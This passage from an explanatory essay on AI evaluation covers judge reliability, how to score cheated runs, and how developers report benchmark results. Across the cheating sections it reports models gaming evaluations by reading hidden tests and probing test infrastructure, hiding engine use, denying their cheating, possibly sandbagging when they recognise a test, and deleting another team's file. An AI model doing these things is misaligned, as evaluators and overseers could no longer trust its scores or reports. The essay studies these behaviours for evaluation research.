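GPT-5.5 typically accepted the broad argument and then based its verdict on one technical point, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Even a stronger mathematician couldn't settle that from the proof alone, because the answer depends on the standard the graders are meant to apply. The limited list of scores also contributed to disagreements. Of the 45 proofs that only the panel passed, 32 had received a 4 or a 5 from the human, scores the judges weren't allowed to give.

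### Lessons from wargames

Wargames, in which players act out a conflict or crisis, often have no correct answers either. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) draws on about two centuries of argument over how closely wargame umpires should follow a rulebook. Epstein's test used 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise about the Hugging Face break-in. Players stated their chance of success, an adjudicator converted this into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed how the adjudicator set the target.

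In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the player's arguments added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could set its own target, it chose 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

| Who sets the target | Equivalent in an AI evaluation | Outcomes that changed when the same judge ruled again |
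|---|---|---|
| The rulebook | A fixed scoring rule | None |
| The rulebook, with adjustments by the judge | A rubric the judge may adjust | 2.9% for Claude Opus 5, 6.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| The judge alone | A holistic grade | 15.9% for Claude Opus 5, 13.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |

How freely the judge could rule affected outcomes more than which model was judging. When the judge ruled freely, switching models changed only about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than rerunning the same model did, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference.

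A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but 24 became successes and 16 became failures, so the number of successes rose by only eight. Someone who checked only the pass rate would have concluded that the panel made little difference.

The judges also gave no useful warning about doubtful cases. Panel members could answer "not sure" but never did in 1,511 rulings, and wide disagreement within the panel didn't predict which outcomes would differ from the rulebook's. A judge that does abstain may do so on clear cases. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short factual answers and marked 12 of 200 sampled cases "unclear", but one of the researchers found only three of the 12 unclear and seven plainly correct. An evaluator who refers only the judge's doubtful cases to a person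 will probably miss many mistakes.

The exercise had no correct answers, so Epstein measured stability rather than accuracy. A judge required to follow a bad rulebook would be consistently wrong. Epstein has not yet tested these methods on ordinary AI grading, and runs a consultancy that could profit from their wider use.

### The adjudication statement

Epstein proposes that anyone publishing AI-judged results include an eight-item adjudication statement. The table applies the statement to the invented hacking test, assuming that automatic checks grade 85 of the 100 tasks and an AI judge grades the other 15, including task 14.

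| Item | What the evaluator might report |
|---|---|
| Method | The judge may depart from the answer key if it gives a reason. It may abstain, in which case a person grades the run. |
| Judge | The model's exact version, provider, settings and harness |
| Rubric | The full text and the order in which the judge saw the runs |
| Agreement between judges | Another developer's model changed 3 of the 15 grades. |
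| Judge's share of the score | 15% |
| Human audit | Two security experts regraded 10 runs and disagreed with the judge on one. |
| Grades behind the conclusion | If the six copied solutions are excluded, the grade on task 14 decides whether the score reaches 70%. |
| Self-disagreement | A second run of the same judge changed one of the 15 grades. |

The item on grades behind the conclusion comes from a pattern in the wargame. One published finding drew on 190 rulings and held in every adjudicator's first run. Another drew on only 15 and changed under four of the six AI adjudicators.

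Most of these items take little effort to report, though the repeat run and the audit require extra work. Epstein concedes in the statement that nobody had audited the rulings and that the exact model versions were not on record.

### How far a judge can move a score

The judge's share matters because it limits how much a change of judge can do. If *w* is the judge's share of the score, *m* is the result on the automatically checked part and *j* is the result on the judged part, each between 0 and 1, then

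$$\text{score} = (1-w)\,m + w\,j$$

Replacing the judge changes only *j*, so the score moves by *w* times the difference between *j* and the new value, *j′*. Since that difference can't exceed 1, a new judge that controls 15% of the score can move it by at most 15 points out of 100. The change will usually be smaller. For example, if the new judge's pass rate on its part is 10 percentage points lower, the score falls by 1.5 points.

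Changing a few grades can still reverse a result. Suppose model A passes 62 of the 85 automatically checked tasks and 10 of the 15 judged ones, for a score of 72%. Model B passes 65 and 5, for 70%. A second judge agrees about model B but passes model A on only 7 of the judged tasks. Those three changed grades lower model A's score to 69%, behind model B and below the 70% mark.

The bound shows when the choice of judge can't affect the result. A model with at least 70 automatic passes reaches the mark under any judge, and a model with 54 or fewer can't reach it. The ranking of two models is certain to hold only if one leads by more than 15 tasks on the automatic part, since a new judge could favor one model and penalize the other.

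All of this assumes that a task's score is the sum of its criterion scores. If a task passes only when every criterion passes, as in *ShellBench*, a judge that rules on one criterion out of ten can fail every task.

### When the whole panel is wrong

A panel corrects mistakes only if its members make different ones. Suppose each judge is wrong on 10% of answers, including 6% on which all the judges make the same mistake, perhaps because they learned it from similar training data. Their other mistakes are independent. The majority vote will be wrong on about 6.5% of answers with three judges and about 6% with nine. Adding judges reduces the errors caused by independent mistakes, but not those caused by shared mistakes, on which the panel votes unanimously.

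Epstein describes a case from a benchmark on Australian clinical policy. Eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer to a question, and an AI auditor checking the answer key agreed with them, even though the policy document contradicted that answer.

A larger study, by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, covered 1,404 conference submissions. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that reviews by eight models from different families together missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The eight models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. After reading each other's reviews, the models agreed more with each other but no more with the human ratings. Discussion between AI judges can therefore produce a consensus without making their judgments more reliable.

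In the same study, nine AI adjudicators all contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews. Some of that difference is expected, because the conference presumably based its decisions on the human reviews. Human reviewers can also share blind spots, so a weakness that only they mention may not be real.

Averaging repeated runs of one AI judge doesn't correct a bias that the runs share. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 230 papers five times. Averaging the runs left its agreement with the real accept-or-reject decisions at a kappa of about 0.05, because its scores were consistently too generous.

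Escalating a disputed grade to another AI may not help either. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used judges from three model families to decide whether a review had found a deliberately planted error, and all three agreed in 93.5% of cases. Uncertain cases went to Claude Sonnet 4.6, already a member of the panel, which was given the full paper and confirmed the majority 92.3% of the time. Having the full paper was an advantage, but a mistake that came from the model itself could easily have survived. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as part of reliability, and evaluators who rely on panels should measure it.

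### Finding evidence and making the ruling

Much of this matters less if the AI looks for evidence and a person makes the ruling. In the dispute over task 14, an AI could search the session record, find the moment when the model used the upload form, and quote the sentence in the task description about the login page. A reviewer can check both in minutes without trusting the AI. The reviewer would then decide whether the upload form was an acceptable way in.

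An AI judge works best when it finds a problem. A missing citation or a counterexample is equally good whichever model found it, but a report that nothing is wrong is only as good as the search. Even a harsh AI reviewer can miss the real problem. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one flaw in each of 200 published papers, and four AI reviewers found between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. The same models had recommended major revision or rejection for between 17.5% and 100% of the original papers, all of which had passed review at leading journals.

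A person who reads the AI's verdict first may simply adopt it. OpenAI guarded against this in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro by having engineers form an opinion before they saw the automated analysis. The AI could also present the best evidence for each grade without recommending either.

An AI judge may give way when someone objects to its ruling. Aamir and Bin Adil asked models factual questions and then told them, in various ways, that their answers seemed wrong. The smallest models abandoned three to five correct answers for every wrong one they fixed, while the two rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These models are tiny by current standards and weren't acting as judges, but the experiment suggests testing any AI judge that hears appeals by sending it baseless objections and counting how many succeed.

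### Proofs that a machine can check

When a model writes its proof in Lean, a program checks every step, so people hardly need to trust the judge. The result doesn't depend on which company's model wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds, and anyone can rerun the check. Epoch AI concedes that Lean surely has bugs, but expects false passes to be exceedingly rare. Its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark also uses a checker designed to withstand attempts to cheat.

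People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original question. Epoch AI used statements from an existing Google collection for 50 of its 68 problems. It had AI translate the other 18 and warned that errors might remain while it sought more expert review. But checking a short statement is much easier than checking a long proof, and reviewers can do it before any model attempts the problem.

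Most disputed grades have no such statement to prove. Nobody has defined a legitimate break-in precisely enough for a program to settle the dispute over the upload form. Even in mathematics, writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. One OpenAI model's proof of an Erdős problem filled 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. Epoch AI's benchmark gives each model a budget of $300 per problem. A pass is close to indisputable, but a model that found a correct proof and ran out of money while translating it into Lean would get the same grade as one that found nothing.

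## How to score cheating and doubtful results

Even when everyone agrees about what happened in every run, an evaluator has to decide how to count runs where the model cheated. That decision can change a score much more than regrading any disputed answer. In the invented hacking test, regrading task 14 changes the score by about one point, while changing the rule for the six copied solutions can change it by six. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the same kind of choice changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

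### How METR measures a time horizon

METR reports a model's ability on software tasks as a time horizon, which uses the time a skilled person needs for a task as the measure of its difficulty. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR then fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success as a logistic (S-shaped) function of the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, then

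$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half for any *k*. With a horizon of 8 hours and *k* = 1, a model succeeds on 89% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. These times are how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

The horizon is very sensitive to results on the longest tasks. Suppose a test's longest tasks take a person 16 hours, *k* is 1, and only those tasks count. A model that passes 10 out of 20 has a horizon of 16 hours. If it passes 15, the horizon is 48 hours, and if it passes 18, it is 144 hours. The test has no 144-hour tasks, so that figure comes entirely from extending the curve beyond the data. A scoring rule that turns a few failures on long tasks into passes can therefore multiply the horizon.

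### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. In some runs, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
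|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer notes that, under the first rule, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under the last rule, it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. The interval for the middle rule extends to more than five years of full-time work.

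Each interval measures the uncertainty in the time horizon under one scoring rule, so the overlap between the first two doesn't mean that the two rules nearly agree. More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which rule is right. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours is well beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

### What each rule assumes

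Cheating can be counted as failure because the model was supposed to solve the problem within the rules and didn't. Counting it this way also keeps comparisons fair. NIST's *Background*, part of a guide to cheating written by its testing center, CAISI, points out that loopholes effectively penalize models that follow the instructions more closely. But a failure is supposed to mean that the model couldn't do the task, and a model that took a shortcut may never have tried to do it properly.

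Discarding the runs treats them as no evidence either way, but cheated runs aren't a random sample. Without them, METR had no data for several of its informative long tasks. The rule can also reward failed attempts to cheat. Suppose that in the hacking test the model also looked for a solution file in four of its 28 failed runs and found nothing. If the evaluator discards those four along with the six copied solutions, the score is 66 out of 90, or 73.3%, higher than the 72% the model would get if every copied solution counted as a success.

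Counting cheating as success makes sense if the question is what a model can achieve by any means. Criminals won't ask a model to follow a benchmark's rules, and breaking into the scoring system may take skill. But a model that passes a hacking test by copying instructions from a file it found has shown little about whether it could break into a bank, because the bank's servers are unlikely to contain such a file.

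All three rules make an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Let *s* be the share of runs it passed honestly, *c* the share it passed by cheating, and *q* the chance that it would have passed the cheated runs honestly. Its expected honest score is

$$s + qc$$

Counting cheating as failure sets *q* to 0, and counting it as success sets *q* to 1. Discarding only the cheated passes gives a score of *s*/(1 − *c*), which amounts to assuming that *q* has that same value, so that the model would have done as well on the tasks it cheated on as on the rest. This assumption is probably too generous if the model cheats when it gets stuck, but it may be about right if the model cheats whenever a shortcut is available.

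The best way to estimate *q* is to remove the shortcut and run the task again. This can take several rounds, because a model may find another shortcut. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but 26.1% if cheated passes are counted as failures. Leaving those passes out of the total instead would give about 31%. Under the strictest warning, which listed forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure, Kouremetis's measure of how often models cheated fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still produced cheated passes, however, and the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more when given a warning.

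### METR's conclusion about the danger threshold

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which both suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. OpenAI had the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions.

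Undetected cheating would normally have raised the benchmark scores, so if they were still unremarkable, the model's real ability was probably no higher, unless it was deliberately underperforming. The trend is weaker evidence than the scores, because danger-threshold tests are meant partly to catch a model that departs from the trend.

METR also didn't attach a probability to its conclusion. "We do not believe" could mean a 1% chance that the model had crossed the threshold or a 20% chance, and someone deciding on safeguards would need to know which was closer.

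### What counts as cheating

Evaluators also define cheating differently. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt didn't forbid it and the model didn't realize this. Such a solution can mean that the test isn't measuring what the evaluator thinks it is. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes two main kinds. In one, the model finds information about the solution that it wouldn't have in a realistic setting. In the other, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

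The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts more weight on rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly disallowed action that a model takes to reach a goal in a way the task should not permit. By "cheating", AISI doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists three forms of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. An action can count as cheating without making any test score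 wrong, so the definition covers some careless or harmful work as well as attempts to fool a grader.

These definitions would probably give different answers about the model's use of the open upload form on task 14.

| Definition | Did the model cheat on task 14? |
|---|---|
| METR | Arguable, because the open form could be a bug in the test or a legitimate weakness of the target |
| NIST | Yes, if the designers intended the model to defeat the login page |
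| AISI | Probably not, since the model attacked the right server and broke no stated rule |
| Gray Swan | Probably not, unless avoiding the login page undermined the goal |

NIST's definition protects the measurement best, but it lets an evaluator penalize a model for breaking an unstated rule. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reduces this problem by telling evaluators to put all the rules they intend to enforce, and no others, in the prompt. CAISI found that its own prompts had been both too loose and too strict. On one hacking benchmark, it had forbidden models to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, although it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. It now allows the download. It also tells the model that causing the required effect without using the specified flaw counts as a failure. A similar sentence in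 task 14 would have prevented the dispute.

The wording of the instructions can change the result. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that it was being evaluated on its "ability to play chess" and left a chess engine accessible. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When Hoang added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra didn't use the engine in any of five attempts. The sample is small, but it suggests that at least some apparent cheating is a response to ambiguous instructions. Kouremetis's results show that clear instructions don't always prevent cheating.

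Some tests have no intended solution to compare with. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network in which the designers deliberately planted no way in. A reviewer can object that the model went outside the target or broke a stated rule, but not that it took the wrong route. That removes disputes like the one over task 14, but makes it more important to define the target precisely.

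### Finding the cheating

A scoring rule for cheating can be applied only if someone detects the cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found AI judges highly effective at detecting cheating on programming tasks in unambiguous cases, but disputed cases are usually ambiguous. NIST recommends showing AI reviewers the intended solution, combining the verdicts of several reviewers, and using their disagreements to find unclear rules.

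A model's own account of whether it cheated is unreliable. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models disavowed cheating strategies when asked. A year later, AISI found that models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Every model AISI tested for cheating had attempted it, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of models at five. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its AI monitor may miss some attempts. AISI also reviews the records by hand before it publishes any capability result.

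### Rare and common cheating

NIST suggests that evaluators may discard cheated runs when cheating is rare. If it is common and affects many tasks, they might instead have an AI judge check every run and automatically mark violations as failures. Discarding runs made sense for the models CAISI was studying in 2025. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found only three successful cases of cheating by GPT-5 and one by o3. In Kouremetis's study the following summer, 37.1% of all passes without a warning involved cheating. Under NIST's approach, evaluators who see rates like that should normally count cheating as failure.

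The evaluator learns how common cheating was only after the test. Two models in the same comparison could then be scored under different rules, and an evaluator who cared about the result could choose what counts as "rare" after seeing the scores. Setting the cutoff for "rare" in advance, or using one rule for every model, would prevent this.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* avoids the problem because it measures cheating rather than ability. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The margins of error are wide. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs. A company that publishes an ability score could publish a cheating rate next to it. Buyers could then tell a model that solves 70% of tasks honestly from one that solves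 50% honestly and cheats on another 20%.

### Which way doubt should fall

A rule that denies credit for doubtful runs is strict in a test of ability, where developers want a high score, but lenient in a test for danger, where a low score makes the model look safer. If the copied solutions in the hacking test count as failures, the score falls to 66%, below the threshold that signals a dangerous model. METR's standard rule also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the lowest of its three time horizons, which is the most reassuring result for anyone worried that the model could automate AI research.

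An evaluator can therefore use different rules for leaderboards and dangerous-capability evaluations without being inconsistent. On a leaderboard, it can fail every cheated run and tell developers in advance that it will. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, it should treat a cheated run as a sign that it doesn't yet know what the model can do.

Doubtful failures deserve the same treatment. A model may fail because its harness crashed, because it refused, or because it recognized the test and held back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than its predecessor, and did slightly worse on some biology tests. Mowshowitz worries that it might be deliberately underperforming. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, but this could mean either that it noticed less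 or that it revealed less. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's open misbehavior, but would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

Evaluators can go too far in denying a model the benefit of the doubt. If they counted every crash and refusal as a success on a dangerous task, any sufficiently unreliable model would appear dangerous. They need an estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous and a rule for what probability is too high.

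### A cut-off for treating a model as dangerous

Let *p* be the probability that the model really has the dangerous capability. A company that treats a harmless model as dangerous pays the cost of a false alarm, *F*, which includes delays, extra safeguards and the legitimate work those safeguards block. Treating a dangerous model as harmless has the cost of a miss, *M*. This is the average harm that the extra precautions would have prevented, counting the many misses that would come to nothing. The expected cost of caution is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of carrying on as normal is *pM*. Caution is cheaper when

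$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Treat the model as dangerous above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times | 16.7% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the company should act once the probability that the model is dangerous reaches about one in 21. A finding that the model is "probably not dangerous" is therefore far from enough to justify treating it as safe.

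The cut-off gives a better answer for the hacking test than passing or failing all six copied solutions. Suppose for simplicity that a model is dangerous if it can score 70% honestly and harmless otherwise. If the pass on task 14 stands, the model has 66 honest passes and would have needed to solve at least four of the six copied tasks itself to reach 70%. If it had a 30% chance of solving each one, independently of the others, the probability of solving at least four would be about 7%. That is above the 4.8% cut-off, so the company should treat the model as dangerous. With a 20% chance on each, the probability would be only 1.7%, which is below the cut-off. The real probabilities would probably be higher, because a model that can solve one of these tasks is more likely to be able to solve the others.

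The grade on task 14 can still matter. If the model fails that task, it needs five of the six, and even with a 30% chance on each, the probability of that falls to 1.1%.

Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a few percentage points, but a low cut-off doesn't require much precision. The company only has to decide whether it can confidently put the chance below one in 20, and a horizon between 13 and 11,400 hours isn't enough by itself to justify that confidence.

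A more serious problem is that *F* and *M* are partly value judgments, and whoever chooses them largely decides the result. Suppose a miss does society 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the developer bears all the harm from a false alarm and only a tenth of the harm from a miss. For the developer, a miss is then only twice as bad as a false alarm, so it would wait until the probability reached 33%. This is a reason to have somebody else set the ratio, or at least to make the developer publish the one it uses.

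The right cut-off also depends on the precaution. Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm, unnecessary monitoring does 1 and unnecessarily withholding the model does 20. If either precaution would prevent the harm from a miss, the cut-offs are about 1% for monitoring and 17% for withholding. A doubtful result can therefore justify closer monitoring without justifying withholding the model.

### Precautionary classifications

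Anthropic and OpenAI have both made decisions under uncertainty without stating a probability. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it did. Anthropic's ruling on Mythos 5.1 and CB-1 followed the same pattern in 2026, as did OpenAI's first restrictions on Astra.

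Anthropic's October 2024 policy explicitly required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. The current procedures at both companies depend more on the judgment of the people who sign the decision, and neither company tells outsiders how much doubt is enough to treat a model as having crossed a threshold.

The obvious objection to constant precaution is that it makes the thresholds meaningless. At a cut-off of 4.8%, about 20 of every 21 models right at the line are harmless. The company has accepted these false alarms, but a customer or legislator who sees only the label can't tell a model that is probably dangerous from one that the company couldn't clear. Precaution can also weaken the reason to test. If a company will apply the safeguards anyway, an expensive laboratory study may look like a waste of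 money, and then nobody finds out when models become dangerous. And if nearly every new model gets the label, the company will be tempted to weaken the safeguards that the label triggers.

These are good reasons to separate what a company has found from how it treats the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 and CB-2. For Astra, the precautionary stage lasted only 25 days and ended in a finding that the model met the Critical threshold. By November, Mowshowitz could quote definite rulings on OpenAI's next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which were released together. Both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. Only GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so that threshold still distinguished between the two models.

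A precautionary label would be more useful if it came with a rough probability, the evidence that could justify removing the label, and a date for the next test. If the probability hasn't changed after several rounds of testing, the company needs a better test.

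## Whether developers grade in their own favour

High scores on ability tests help a developer sell its model, while low scores on danger tests help it avoid delays and extra safeguards. If these incentives affect grading, we should expect developers to grade ability tests generously and danger tests strictly. Some tests measure both ability and danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, advertises a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It also rates the model Critical for cybersecurity. A company that exaggerated this score to impress customers would also be exaggerating the danger.

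### Eight self-reported scores

Epoch AI looked for generous grading by comparing developers' reported GPQA-Diamond scores with scores from its own runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, and all eight models were released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
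| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. But the comparison could not have detected a small bias. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its score by roughly 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. If a reported score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch AI's, at least six of the seven would be higher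 about 6% of the time. This is at most weak evidence that developers grade themselves slightly generously, and the difference is too small to change anyone's view of a model.

GPQA-Diamond also leaves developers little room to grade generously, since a program checks the letter chosen against an answer key that outsiders can use too. Developers have more choices on FrontierMath. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved 32% of the problems with a programming tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI also got a lower score than OpenAI for the larger o3. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing power or a different set of problems, any of which could produce a higher score without any answer being graded wrongly.

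### 62.7% or 99.9%

The dispute over Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was also about the harness. This benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. The maintainer, ARC Prize, used a minimal harness so that every model would play under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) blamed the harness for Sol's low score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarizes old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output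 tokens. OpenAI argued that these settings better reflect what customers get because its own products use them.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if the settings and cost are clearly reported.

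When OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, one of which included OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls that harness the "Provider Adapter" and gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
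| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize now publishes both columns and treats them as measuring different things. The standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

OpenAI did not grade itself here. Only ARC Prize can call a score "Verified", and it can invalidate a result or bar a developer from future tests, with advice from an independent academic panel. It accepts donations from AI companies, but staff and board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about its models. But ARC Prize doesn't seem to have followed all of its rules. Its policy caps each run at $10,000, and the cheapest of the 12 Astra runs cost $17,332.

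OpenAI did control how it presented the scores. Its announcement led with 99.9% and disclosed the changed harness in a footnote. The results table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, and admits that its own launch coverage left out the difference. A forum user, intenex, called the row "extremely misleading" and quoted an OpenAI estimate that Sol would score about 30% with the same harness as Astra, but defended the 99.9% as valid on the grounds that the original harness had handicapped the models. Astra is far ahead of Sol on either fair comparison, so the table misled readers mainly about the size of the lead.

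Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that some of OpenAI's other figures changed during the launch. Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, and the FrontierMath score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%. OpenAI later restored both original figures. Other changes helped competitors, including increases of one to two points for two Anthropic models on a health test. A draft sent to journalists had given Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's run at maximum effort. The later figure of 99.9% matches the run at high effort, so OpenAI probably replaced one genuine score with a better one.

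OpenAI told Forlini that scores normally vary by a few points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They added that OpenAI had not even disclosed how many items its hallucination test had. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to explain them. The reversals look to me more like the result of a disorganized launch than of a plan to inflate scores, but outsiders can't check which hallucination rate was right.

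The choice of harness still matters. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but again only with the adapter.

### Who graded the olympiad proofs

In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students that requires written proofs. The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, using the same criteria as for students (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI used three former medalists, who graded each proof independently and then agreed on every score, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

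It matters whether official graders or former medalists mark the proofs, because the official graders work from a marking scheme. vEnhance (2025), who was a coordinator in both years, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the organizers write the scheme before the exam to set how many points each kind of partial progress earns. According to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that OpenAI's grading had not followed the official guidelines, so nobody could verify its claim to a gold medal. Luong worked for a competitor, but his objection is reasonable. Former medalists can recognize a complete proof without the scheme, but they may not know how many points to deduct for a small gap.

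The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) criticises even Google DeepMind's kind of grading. It describes claims of "officially graded" AI solutions as misrepresentations at best, because consulting a few coordinators is different from grading through channels that all the responsible officials have endorsed. It calls for an arbiter outside the AI companies to set the conditions. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, did publicly confirm Google DeepMind's score.

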